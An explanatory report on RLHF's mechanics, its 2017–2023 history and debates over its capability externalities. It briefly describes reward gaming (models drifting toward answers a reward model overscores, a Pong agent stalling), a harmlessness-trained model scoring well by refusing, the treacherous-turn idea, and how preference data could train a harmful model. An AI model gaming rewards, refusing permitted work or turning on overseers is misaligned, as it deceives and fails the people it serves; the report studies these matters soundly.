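# How alignment researchers weighed capability externalities when developing feedback-based training

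## How feedback training works and what a capability externality is

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Its most widely used product since 2017 has been a family of training methods in which people judge a model's outputs and developers adjust the model to earn better judgements. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT, and by 2023 Anthropic, Google and Meta were using it for their chatbots too (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

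Many of the researchers who developed RLHF worried that humans could lose control of advanced AI. Their methods made models behave better but also made them more useful, and useful models attract customers, investors and competitors, who may speed up the development of dangerous systems. So the researchers had to decide whether to develop the methods, whether to publish them, and whether to release the resulting models. The side effect that worried them is called a *capability externality*, a by-product of safety research that makes AI systems more capable or helps companies develop them faster. Its size depended partly on what feedback training does to a model.

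### Training on human comparisons

Developers first train a language model on a vast body of text, mostly from the internet, adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside it) until it predicts each next fragment of text well. This stage, called pretraining, produces a poor assistant on its own. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares how two models responded to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a convention on plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, answered in two sentences.

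Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, and RLHF is one part of it. The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI made the InstructGPT models from its text predictor GPT-3. First, about 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using a set of roughly 13,000 prompts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning and uses no reward signal.

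Good examples are slow to write, and people can judge many things they can't demonstrate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asking which was better. The comparisons took about an hour of human time, and the researchers didn't have to write a formula for a backflip.

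OpenAI applied the same idea to text. Its contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, collected its comparisons in live chat (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). At each turn, a crowdworker saw two replies and picked the more helpful one. In separate sessions, the workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply.

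Reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than people can supply by hand, so developers train a second model to predict them. This is the reward model (Anthropic's papers call it a preference model). It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. Two scores turn into a prediction about people through this formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

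Here $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers, and $e$ is a constant, about 2.718. The probability follows a logistic curve, which rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1 as $r_A - r_B$ increases and equals one half when the scores tie. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probability. The formula goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry in 1952. Christiano and colleagues compared it to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to predict who will win.

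Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, and $1/(1+e^{-1})$ is 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 people in 100 would choose A. A contractor then compares the two answers, and the training loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the contractor's choice. If the contractor picks A, the loss is $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$, and training moves the scores slightly further apart. If the contractor picks B, the loss is $-\ln 0.27 = 1.31$, and training pushes the scores towards each other about 2.7 times as hard. Over tens of thousands of comparisons, the scores settle where the predicted percentages best fit the recorded choices.

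A reward model is limited by the quality of the human choices it is fitted to, and people disagree about which response is better. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (usually proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If training continues long enough, the model drifts towards answers that the reward model scores too highly. Bai and colleagues measured this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They then trained an assistant against one reward model and scored its answers with both. The two sets of scores agreed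 until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores.

To hold the drift in check, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The full training objective is:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

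The symbols are:

- $x$ is a prompt, drawn from a collection $D$, and $y$ is an answer to it.
- $\pi$ is the model in training, which gives every possible answer a probability, and $\max_\pi$ means that training looks for the model that makes the whole expression as large as possible.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, taken over prompts and over the answers that the model writes.
- $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score.
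- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning.
- $\mathrm{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' probabilities have moved apart. It is the average of $\ln\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the new model's answers, and it is zero when the two models are identical.
- $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

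The penalty can be very small. Anthropic set $\beta$ at 0.001, and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty came to less than a tenth of a point. Bai and colleagues suspected that they could have left it out. They relied more on fresh data, collecting comparisons of their newest models' answers roughly every week and retraining the reward model on them.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps this procedure but has an AI model make some or all of the comparisons. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) presented a version called Constitutional AI, in which a model used a short written list of principles to choose the less harmful answers, while people still judged helpfulness.

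RLHF no longer dominates post-training as it did in early 2023. In the November 2026 edition of his book, Lambert places it alongside supervised fine-tuning and a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems.

### Capability externalities and the terms around them

Economists use "externality" for a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, applied the word to safety research. A technique that improves a model on some measure of safety may also raise its general capabilities (its accuracy, reasoning and planning on ordinary tasks), and that rise is the externality. They did not consider it harmful in itself, since a more intelligent model can avoid more mistakes and can also do more damage, but they thought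 it made the net effect on safety hard to judge. One of their main examples was training on user preferences, which they argued can make models more generally intelligent, "as users prefer smarter models".

Their definition covers only effects on the model itself. This report uses a broader one that also includes effects on the pace of development, because a method could leave a model's abilities unchanged and still bring in the money to build a bigger model.

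*Dual use* is an older term from export control for goods with both civilian and military applications. In AI, it covers any technique that can be used both to protect and to harm. RLHF is dual-use because it trains a model towards whatever the raters reward. Anthropic's crowdworkers recorded which of two replies was more harmful. A developer who used those choices as preferences would get a model trained to do harm. The more common worry was about commercial use. Casper and colleagues called for scrutiny of how RLHF "as an alignment strategy" relates to RLHF "as an engineering tool", since both use the same algorithm.

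An *alignment tax* is what developers give up to build an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. The Alignment Forum's reference page, *Alignment Tax*, counts extra developer time and computing power as well as lost performance. RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning.

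The tax can also be negative. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested one of the simplest alignment methods, a long prompt containing 14 sample conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. The prompt made small models worse at Python coding problems but made models with 13 and 52 billion parameters better. Anthropic's April 2022 paper on RLHF reported a similar pattern on language tests.

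A negative alignment tax, where an alignment method improves a model's performance, is a capability externality described as a benefit. Researchers who wanted companies to adopt alignment methods hoped for this result because companies already want better products, but people who feared faster AI progress thought it was bad.

*Replaceability* is the degree to which others would have done the same work soon anyway. If a rival would have published the same method 18 months later, the original paper's authors can take credit or blame only for bringing it forward by 18 months. In January 2023 Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2017 paper, defended his early work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. In the comments he called replaceability "a huge correction term" and said it made more sense to ask how many dollars of investment had moved forward in time, and by how much. Oliver Habryka,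 who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled that people defending RLHF research had also argued that the work might well not happen without them. Replaceability reduces both the blame researchers deserve for speeding AI up and the credit they deserve for making it safer.

An *overhang* is unused potential that lets progress jump later if people hold it back now. One example is a pretrained model whose abilities nobody has yet drawn out. If an overhang is large, withholding a method delays progress less than it seems to, and the eventual change is more abrupt.

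### A better model, a better product, a bigger field

Arguments about RLHF often run three effects together. They have different causes, and evidence for one of them may reveal little about the others.

A *more capable model* can do things that it could not do before, however skilfully the user asked. In the April 2022 paper, Bai and colleagues asked whether RLHF teaches new skills or only concentrates a model on part of what it could already do. They found that for much of training the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, as expected if the model is still close to its starting point. They also noted that the results looked much like sampling many answers from the original model and keeping the best. Lambert similarly thinks that pretraining fixes most of a model's potential and post-training draws it out, but he expects this to hold only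 for light post-training, not for the heavy reinforcement learning behind the latest models.

A *more usable product* gives people the same abilities for less effort. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that GPT-3 could already summarise code and answer questions about it if the user prompted it carefully. InstructGPT did so on a plain request. The underlying ability may have changed little, but the added convenience could decide whether a customer with no patience for careful prompting would pay for the product.

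A training technique can bring *more money and more rivals* into the industry. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had an effect equal to about 10 billion dollars of extra investment in AI capabilities, and credited most of its success to RLHF. He worried even more about the number of companies it drew in, with Google and Microsoft now competing directly. This worry is generally called *race dynamics*, the pressure on developers to move faster and test less because rivals might get ahead. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had mattered mainly because the public had underrated language models, and that some other release would soon have corrected the mistake.

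To blame alignment research for the investment and competition, a critic has to show that RLHF improved the product, that the improvement caused the product's success, and that the success attracted investment that would not have arrived at about the same time anyway. A higher benchmark score is relevant only to the first claim. A company could also set off a race by releasing a free chat website with a model trained only by imitation.

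### Timeline

Most of the decisions at issue fell within about a year, from March 2022 to March 2023.

- **June 2017:** Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind publish *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*.
- **March 2022:** OpenAI publishes the InstructGPT paper.
- **Summer 2022:** Anthropic finishes training a first version of its assistant, Claude, and holds it back from release.
- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
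- **December 2022:** Anthropic publishes *Constitutional AI*.
- **7 February 2023:** Microsoft launches Bing Chat, which runs on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4.
- **14 March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4, and Anthropic opens Claude to customers the same day.

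## Why alignment researchers built preference learning, 2015 to 2022

In January 2023, Paul Christiano wrote the fullest explanation of why people who worried about AI risk built RLHF. ChatGPT had been out for less than two months, critics were already blaming RLHF for speeding up AI development, and Christiano had an interest in defending his own record. The research papers from 2017 to 2022 are a useful check on his memory because they predate ChatGPT's release.

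### The case as Christiano remembered it

By his own account, Christiano came to think in 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people, perhaps helped by AI assistants, rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences. Developers would then train the system towards highly rated actions. Other alignment researchers were trying to write human values as a formal utility function, or to define properties such as *corrigibility* (roughly, not resisting correction).

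Christiano didn't expect the simple version of preference learning to be enough. Consequences are hard to judge, and a system might behave well until it could do serious damage faster than anyone could react. Alignment researchers call this a *treacherous turn*. He thought it was very unclear whether these problems would become fatal before or after AI had transformed society, including alignment research.

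Several proposals aimed to fix the first problem by strengthening the human judge. In *amplification*, a person answers a hard question with the help of AI systems that work on parts of it, and the combined answer trains the next system. In *debate*, two models argue for different answers and a person decides which one won. In *recursive reward modelling*, models already trained on feedback help people evaluate more capable ones. All of them require training a model on judgements that are expensive to collect, so nobody could build them without something like RLHF.

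Christiano recalled that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought training on human judgements cost too much to be practical. So they had little interest in what might go wrong with it later. He worked on RLHF partly to remove that objection, so that people would start on the harder problems.

He also argued that it's hard to persuade colleagues to study a speculative failure of RLHF if nobody has run RLHF or seen the failure, and that a working system would show which predicted failures really happened. He thought much of the earlier alignment research dealt with problems that mattered only if learning from feedback needed impossible amounts of data. He wanted alignment researchers to practice turning theory into working systems, and complained that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment, often dismissed plans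 as too complicated to work when he had no experience of making such things work.

Christiano's view of commercial side effects at the time is harder to establish. Oliver Habryka recalled arguing with him and others, in the two years before ChatGPT, that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models. Habryka said, with the caveat that he might be misremembering, that Christiano doubted the effect would be large, because if it were, more people focused on capabilities would already be working on RLHF. This argument has an obvious weakness, since companies may neglect a valuable method because they haven't yet noticed its value.

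Christiano wrote that someone was certain to develop RLHF eventually, and that developing it early let the next stage of research begin sooner. He also thought it was good to steer developers towards a clean method with an adjustable reward and away from improvised fixes.

### From backflips to summaries

The 2017 paper supports what Christiano said about cost. In it, Christiano and colleagues called direct human feedback "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and aimed to reduce the feedback needed by several orders of magnitude. They cited recent warnings about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values, and wrote that communicating real objectives to an AI system would be a significant step towards addressing these concerns. Christiano had considered simulating the human judgements in this first project, but he recalled that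 Dario Amodei, his manager at OpenAI and a co-author, convinced him that using real people would make a more compelling demonstration.

The researchers tested the system on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, with the score hidden from it. Instead, contractors compared pairs of clips, spending three to five seconds on each pair. On the robotics tasks, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses the true score, after 700 comparisons. Results on Atari were less consistent, even with 5,500 comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback beat the standard algorithm because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, the system never got past the first level. The researchers also taught behaviours that had no score. A backflip took 900 comparisons, running on one leg took 800, and keeping level with other cars in Enduro took about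 1,300.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimated in a footnote that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were so close, Christiano and colleagues concluded that further savings in human time would bring diminishing returns. The worry that human feedback would cost too much was wrong, at least for games and simple simulated robots.

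The project also produced the kind of failure that Christiano wanted people to study. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it kept up the same rally indefinitely.

Researchers next tried preference learning on language, but progress was slower than planned. In mid-2017 Christiano and Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's early language models, built a prototype on an LSTM, an older kind of neural network for text, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had hoped to finish a version with language models in the first half of 2018 and a first amplification prototype around the end of that year. He later said both schedules were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. In the meantime, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues continued to work on games, adding human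 demonstrations to the comparisons in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018).

Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017. By Christiano's account, Irving wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate, and was more convinced than Christiano that language was the right place to work. In 2018 he started a larger team. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues published the team's first results in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, on four tasks.

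In two of the tasks, the model had to continue a passage from a novel in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and people picked the best of four continuations. After the model was trained on 5,000 of these choices, people preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description.

The other two tasks were summarising news articles and Reddit posts. After the model was trained on 60,000 of the contractors' choices, they preferred its summaries to ones people had written, by 84% to 16% on news and 96% to 4% on Reddit. But the model mostly copied, lifting whole sentences 98% of the time on news and 71% on Reddit, and contractors liked it slightly less than a baseline that copied the first three sentences. The instructions told contractors to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and a copied sentence is quick to check. Ziegler and colleagues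 admitted a mismatch between the quality they wanted and what their contractors evaluated. Christiano had expected judging to be the hard part, and it went wrong here even on an ordinary task like summarising news.

A coding mistake produced a more alarming result by flipping the signs of both the reward and the penalty that keeps a model's text natural. Ziegler and colleagues had told contractors to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else, in fluent English, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They described the output as "maximally bad" and proposed letting any contractor halt a training run, as workers can stop the line in a Toyota factory. They treated the episode as a bug, but it also showed how little a developer would have to change to train a harmful model with the same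 code and data.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) called learning rewards from human feedback on language tasks important "both from a capability and safety perspective". On capability, it argued that imitation alone can't correct the mistakes a model makes when it generates its own text, and that automatic scores are poor substitutes for human judgement. On safety, it argued that amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling all require people and models to communicate, and that people express complex ideas in language. The link to these harder proposals was in print by 2019, so Christiano did not add it after ChatGPT. But the paper also gave improved capabilities as a reason to do the work.

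### From research project to product

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues returned to the copying problem. They sent comparisons to contractors in large batches, trained the contractors closely and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate. The work took thousands of hours of labelling, and training a larger version, with 6.7 billion parameters, took the equivalent of about 320 days on a single graphics processor.

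Stiennon and colleagues wrote that longer-term concerns about misaligned AI motivated them in part. They wanted to move on to tasks whose output people can't easily judge, and suggested training AI systems to help people judge it. Christiano wrote up the same argument more than two years later.

The move into products is known mainly from Christiano's recollection. Irving left for DeepMind and Christiano took over the team, which polished the summarisation work until it seemed ready for production. Some members then began applying it to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe came to lead that effort, which became a separate team and produced InstructGPT. Others worked on tasks where people needed AI help to judge the result, such as summarising books. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper, succeeded him. The author lists fit this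 account, since Ouyang, Wu, Lowe and Christiano appear on both the 2020 paper and the InstructGPT paper.

By March 2022, when Ouyang and colleagues presented InstructGPT, deployment to customers had become one of the arguments for the research. They wrote that alignment research had been rather abstract, and that using the method in real products showed what worked and what didn't. They conceded that this approach doesn't directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems, but they still called RLHF an important building block in several proposals for aligning such systems.

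Alignment researchers also wanted developers to adopt their techniques. Developers may avoid a technique with a high alignment tax, so Ouyang and colleagues welcomed InstructGPT's low one. The RLHF run used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. People preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. Ouyang and colleagues suggested from this that spending more on aligning existing models was better value than training larger ones, at least for their customers' tasks. They meant this as an argument for funding alignment, but it was an equally good commercial argument for RLHF.

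The prompts came mostly from customers trying out earlier versions of the models. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were therefore training them towards what customers valued, and that a customer might want, for example, a model that keeps people on a website as long as possible.

Anthropic's researchers, several of whom had worked on the OpenAI papers, argued for the same practical approach. Askell and colleagues wrote in December 2021 that anyone who can work on a problem directly "needs a good excuse for not doing so". Alignment researchers used to have one, because they had no general-purpose, highly capable AI to study. Askell and colleagues thought that methods that worked would give researchers a baseline for studying stronger models, while repeated failure would be a persuasive argument for more alignment research and for more caution in building and deploying larger models.

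In April 2022 Bai and colleagues described RLHF as progress towards an initial goal, a set of simple techniques that align models "at present capability levels". They said the next steps were to understand how the techniques scale and to develop others for more advanced systems. They also worried that the training might align models only "on the surface".

### Whether safety staff wanted bigger models

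Later histories of OpenAI add another motive, claiming that safety staff wanted larger language models partly to study human feedback. If so, the side effects of preference learning would include some of the push to build GPT-3 itself, a much larger effect than making GPT-3 follow instructions.

The two groups overlapped. Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, who both worked on the 2017 paper, were first and last author on the GPT-3 paper, and Askell, Radford, Wu and Ziegler were co-authors. Feedback research also benefited from larger models. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the size of the reward model raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the number of comparisons raised it by 1.1. Bai and colleagues, who saw an alignment tax only in models below about 10 billion parameters, concluded that models near the state of the art may have been necessary to learn the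 right lessons.

Christiano wrote that Irving's team had to build a lot of infrastructure for scaling language models because its work ran in parallel with GPT-2. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and judged that he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He thought critics had a better case against safety-minded people helping to train language models than against their work on RLHF.

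None of this shows that anyone at OpenAI trained a larger model because feedback research needed it. The papers of 2019 and 2020 describe feedback experiments on models that OpenAI was building anyway, and the largest summarising model that Stiennon and colleagues trained with human feedback had 6.7 billion parameters, when GPT-3 had 175 billion. The clearest statements that alignment research needs large models come from Anthropic in 2021 and 2022, after GPT-3. Some individuals may well have had this motive, but the papers establish only that feedback researchers had a reason to want larger models.

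### What the authors released and what they warned about

The table covers the 2017 paper and the five papers on language models. *Weights* are a model's trained parameters. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run or modify the model.

| Paper | Released | On misuse | On faster capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Method and videos | Nothing | Hoped to widen the reach of machine learning |
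| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Code for a simpler version, weights of small models, some human choices | Nothing, apart from the sign-flip accident | Gave better capabilities as a reason for the work |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Code for running the 1.3-billion-parameter models, 64,832 comparisons | Manipulation, dependence on the technology, hateful text | Nothing on the pace of AI; warned of job losses from automation |
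| Askell and colleagues, 2021 | Prompt and evaluation questions | Misinformation, censorship, oppression | Warned that some results could help capabilities research |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Method; use of the models through OpenAI's paid service | Easier to produce misinformation and abuse | Presented greater usefulness as a benefit |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Comparisons on helpfulness, with those on harmlessness to follow | Saw no argument from harm against releasing alignment data | Presented better capabilities as a benefit |

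OpenAI released less as the method got closer to a product. In 2019 outsiders could download code, small trained models and some of the human choices, but by 2022 they could only read a description of the method and pay to use the resulting models. Bai and colleagues complained in general terms that sharing data wasn't standard practice among alignment researchers, "as evidenced by some recent work". They wrote that companies might cite user privacy as a reason for keeping data secret, so developers should keep alignment data separate from commercial data and share it openly.

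Among these papers, only the one from December 2021 included a direct warning about helping capabilities research. In it, Askell and colleagues compared ways of training models across a range of sizes. They found that learning from ranked preferences beat imitation, often by more as models grew, while learning from simple right-or-wrong labels did about as well as imitation. These findings would interest anyone trying to build a stronger model, and the researchers acknowledged that such comparisons might be useful for improving capabilities "without regard for safety". Their one-sentence response was that understanding how and why these systems work is essential to making them safer, and that the comparisons help.

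They also warned that people might use progress on alignment as an excuse for carelessness, or decide that the problem was solved. They answered that whoever deploys an AI system must take responsibility for its behaviour. This assigns blame but leaves open how likely the carelessness is and whether publishing makes it worse.

Both replies cite a benefit or a duty without weighing it against the possible harm. To weigh the first warning, Askell and colleagues would have needed at least a rough idea of how much their results would help capabilities research, how soon someone else would have published them, and whether sharing them only with safety researchers would have kept most of the benefit. In the 2020 paper, Stiennon and colleagues listed ways to abuse their method and said there were "few obvious solutions", but they did not weigh the risk of misuse against the benefits either.

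Ouyang and colleagues came closest to weighing a real trade-off. They compared three ways of giving people access to a model. Publishing the weights makes harmful uses hard to limit. Keeping the model inside a few organisations excludes most people. Running it as an online service lets the owner monitor users and cut off abusers, but gives the owner more power and the public less insight. The comparison covers only access to a finished model, and they did not consider whether publishing the training method would help competitors build their own.

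Bai and colleagues made the boldest claim. They agreed that language models can do harm but wrote that "no such argument can be made for alignment data". This is hard to reconcile with their own work. Their harmlessness data recorded which of two replies was worse, and Askell and colleagues, many of them the same people, had warned four months earlier that efficient alignment techniques would work for bad values as well as good ones. Bai and colleagues also feared that alignment could become tied up with "commercial moats", meaning advantages that keep competitors out. If a company can use such data as a moat, releasing it helps competitors catch up. That may be worth accepting for safer models everywhere, but it is a capability externality, and they leave it out of their case for open data.

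None of the five papers published up to March 2022 estimates how much the work might speed up AI development, or weighs that effect against the expected gain in safety. People were discussing the issue by then. Habryka began arguing with RLHF researchers around 2021 about whether their work made language models easier to sell, but these arguments took place in conversation and online comments.

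## Rules for deciding what safety research to do and publish

Between 2018 and 2023, people who worried about AI risk proposed several rules for work that might advance AI capabilities. Researchers could avoid it, keep it private unless they had a reason to share it, restrict it only if its purpose was to improve capabilities, or release it in stages and leave out sensitive details. The InstructGPT paper of March 2022 is a good test of these rules because competitors could read it and it described a method that made GPT-3 both better behaved and easier to sell.

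### Avoid work that raises general capabilities

In June 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika warned that naive attempts to make AI safer can backfire. They proposed judging research by the balance between safety and general capabilities, and supplied a worksheet, the X-Risk Sheet, to help researchers analyse their own papers.

Their broader framework makes RLHF harder to judge. Borrowing from safety engineering, they argued that research can reduce risk indirectly, for example by making safety features cheaper so that developers include more of them. They also listed competitive pressure as a danger. RLHF made good behaviour cheaper to train and may also have increased competition. Weighing these effects requires estimates of their sizes, which a worksheet can't provide.

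Hendrycks defended a stricter rule in an online argument with Paul Christiano. The argument began with a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in a January 2023 interview (*Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*). Altman complained that people treat capabilities and alignment as unrelated when "they're almost the same thing", and said progress on each had helped the other.

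Christiano disagreed with Altman. He wrote that what matters is how safe AI systems are by the time they reach a given level of capability, and that getting there sooner doesn't help. He also rejected the view that safety researchers should avoid anything that makes AI more useful, because this rule would exclude RLHF and much work on robustness (keeping systems reliable on unusual or hostile inputs). He thought researchers who followed it would give up realistic approaches to safety for small delays in AI progress.

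Hendrycks, who posts on LessWrong as Dan H, replied that a better ratio of safety to capabilities was the right goal but a poor guide to everyday decisions. Researchers can't be sure of the side effects, and money, competition and wishful thinking all encourage them to conclude that their own project passes. He wanted them to aim for as little effect on general capabilities as possible. They had plenty of topics left, he argued, such as transparency, anomaly detection and the detection of hidden triggers planted in models. He also blamed InstructGPT for bringing ChatGPT forward. (His profile page, *All of Dan H's Comments + Replies*, lists only a later comment from this exchange. The earlier one is almost certainly his too, because the later one defends it against Christiano's objections.)

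His worry about wishful thinking was reasonable. In February 2023, OpenAI wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress mattered, but also called the separation between the two a false dichotomy. OpenAI had just released ChatGPT, and if it could still endorse the ratio, the ratio wasn't much of a constraint.

Christiano doubted that Hendrycks's "clean" topics were clean. Unreliable systems are hard to sell, so any robustness research that works in practice makes products more valuable. The same goes for honesty research, since confident false statements were a major obstacle to deployment at companies like Google. He preferred to subtract the harm from the benefit:

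$$\text{value} = S - X \cdot T$$

Here $S$ is progress on safety, $T$ is how far the project advances capabilities, and $X$ is how much each unit of that advance counts against the project. In Christiano's example, a mixed project yields 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities, while a clean project yields 1 unit of safety and no capabilities. The mixed project is worth $10 - X$ and the clean one is worth 1, so the mixed project is better if $X$ is below 9. A researcher who follows Hendrycks's rule picks the clean project whatever $X$ is.

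Dan H answered that he was talking about general capabilities, not commercial value. He accepted that a safer system is more likely to reach the market, but thought this effect was very small compared with working on capabilities directly. His examples of general capabilities included reasoning, planning, helpfulness, informativeness and carrying out clear instructions. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to do the last three, so RLHF fails the test under his definition even if it adds no knowledge or reasoning ability. RLHF might pass under a narrower definition that counts only what a model can do when a skilled user prompts it.

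He argued that when a goal combines safety and capabilities, researchers could work on only the safety parts. In his account, truthfulness combines accuracy, which is a capability, with calibration (expressing the right degree of confidence) and honesty (reporting what the model internally represents), which are safety goals. Anthropic's separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness would allow a similar split. But a model trained only to be harmless can score well by refusing to answer, so a developer who wants a usable assistant has to train for both.

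Dan H also used replaceability to argue against working on RLHF. He argued that once a problem is tractable, companies that want superhuman models have a strong incentive to solve it themselves, so alignment researchers should work on something else. Christiano used much the same premise to argue that RLHF research did little harm. Replaceability also reduces the benefit of the research, so it is better to ask what else the researchers could have done with those years.

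Christiano answered in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that a field that avoids every commercially useful problem may end up doing no engineering and then struggle to implement its own proposals. This is a fair objection to avoiding all commercially useful work, but Hendrycks and his colleagues ran plenty of experiments on the topics he recommended.

Even research on those topics can advance capabilities. Dan H wrote that transparency research had produced "pretty much zero capabilities externalities". But another commenter pointed to Hyena Hierarchy, a model design that promised to handle much longer texts and drew on interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model), including Anthropic's.

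Hendrycks and his co-authors later tried to measure the problem in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which studied how scores on safety benchmarks relate to general knowledge and reasoning. It found that many safety benchmarks closely track general capabilities, so a developer can present an ordinary improvement in capabilities as progress on safety. Such measurements help identify misleading benchmarks, but they would not have let a researcher in 2017 predict whether a new training method would bring in customers in 2022.

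### Putting a price on the side effects

Christiano also proposed a rough calculation for the whole field, which *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, a LessWrong post from 2023, quotes and adapts. It uses three numbers:

- $A$ is the number of researchers working on existential safety as a share of all AI researchers. Christiano suggested 1% or 10%.
- $B$ is how much these researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore side effects, compared with what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%.
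- $C$ is the harm from advancing capabilities by a month, divided by the benefit of advancing safety by a month. He guessed 10.

In one month, safety researchers advance their own field by a month and capabilities by roughly $A \times B$ months. The harm as a share of the benefit is then:

$$A \times B \times C = 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 10 = 0.1$$

On these guesses, side effects cancel a tenth of the value of safety research, or a hundredth if $A$ is 1%. But $B$ is an average over all safety work, and RLHF was probably far from average. If a project helps capabilities as much as direct capabilities work would, $B$ is 1, and with $A$ at 10%, the harm cancels the whole benefit. The calculation is a good argument against worrying about every small side effect, but it doesn't show that RLHF's benefits outweighed its harm.

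*The Security Mindset* applied the same letters to a single publication. Its $A$ compares the number of people who would use the paper for alignment with the number who would use it for capabilities. This matters for RLHF because Christiano's version counts only safety researchers' own work, while any company that wants a better product can also use a published method. The post doesn't explain how to combine its three ratios, and it says hard numbers are "essentially impossible to conjure". It suggests that if the case for publishing depends on one of these unknowns, sharing the work openly may not be safe.

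Its author later stopped strongly supporting the post, citing criticism from Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher. Nanda argued that newcomers tend to wildly overestimate the harm their work could do, become anxious and leave the field. He could not reliably answer the questions about indirect effects even for his own research. The author agreed and wrote that fear of advancing capabilities even slightly had held back their progress.

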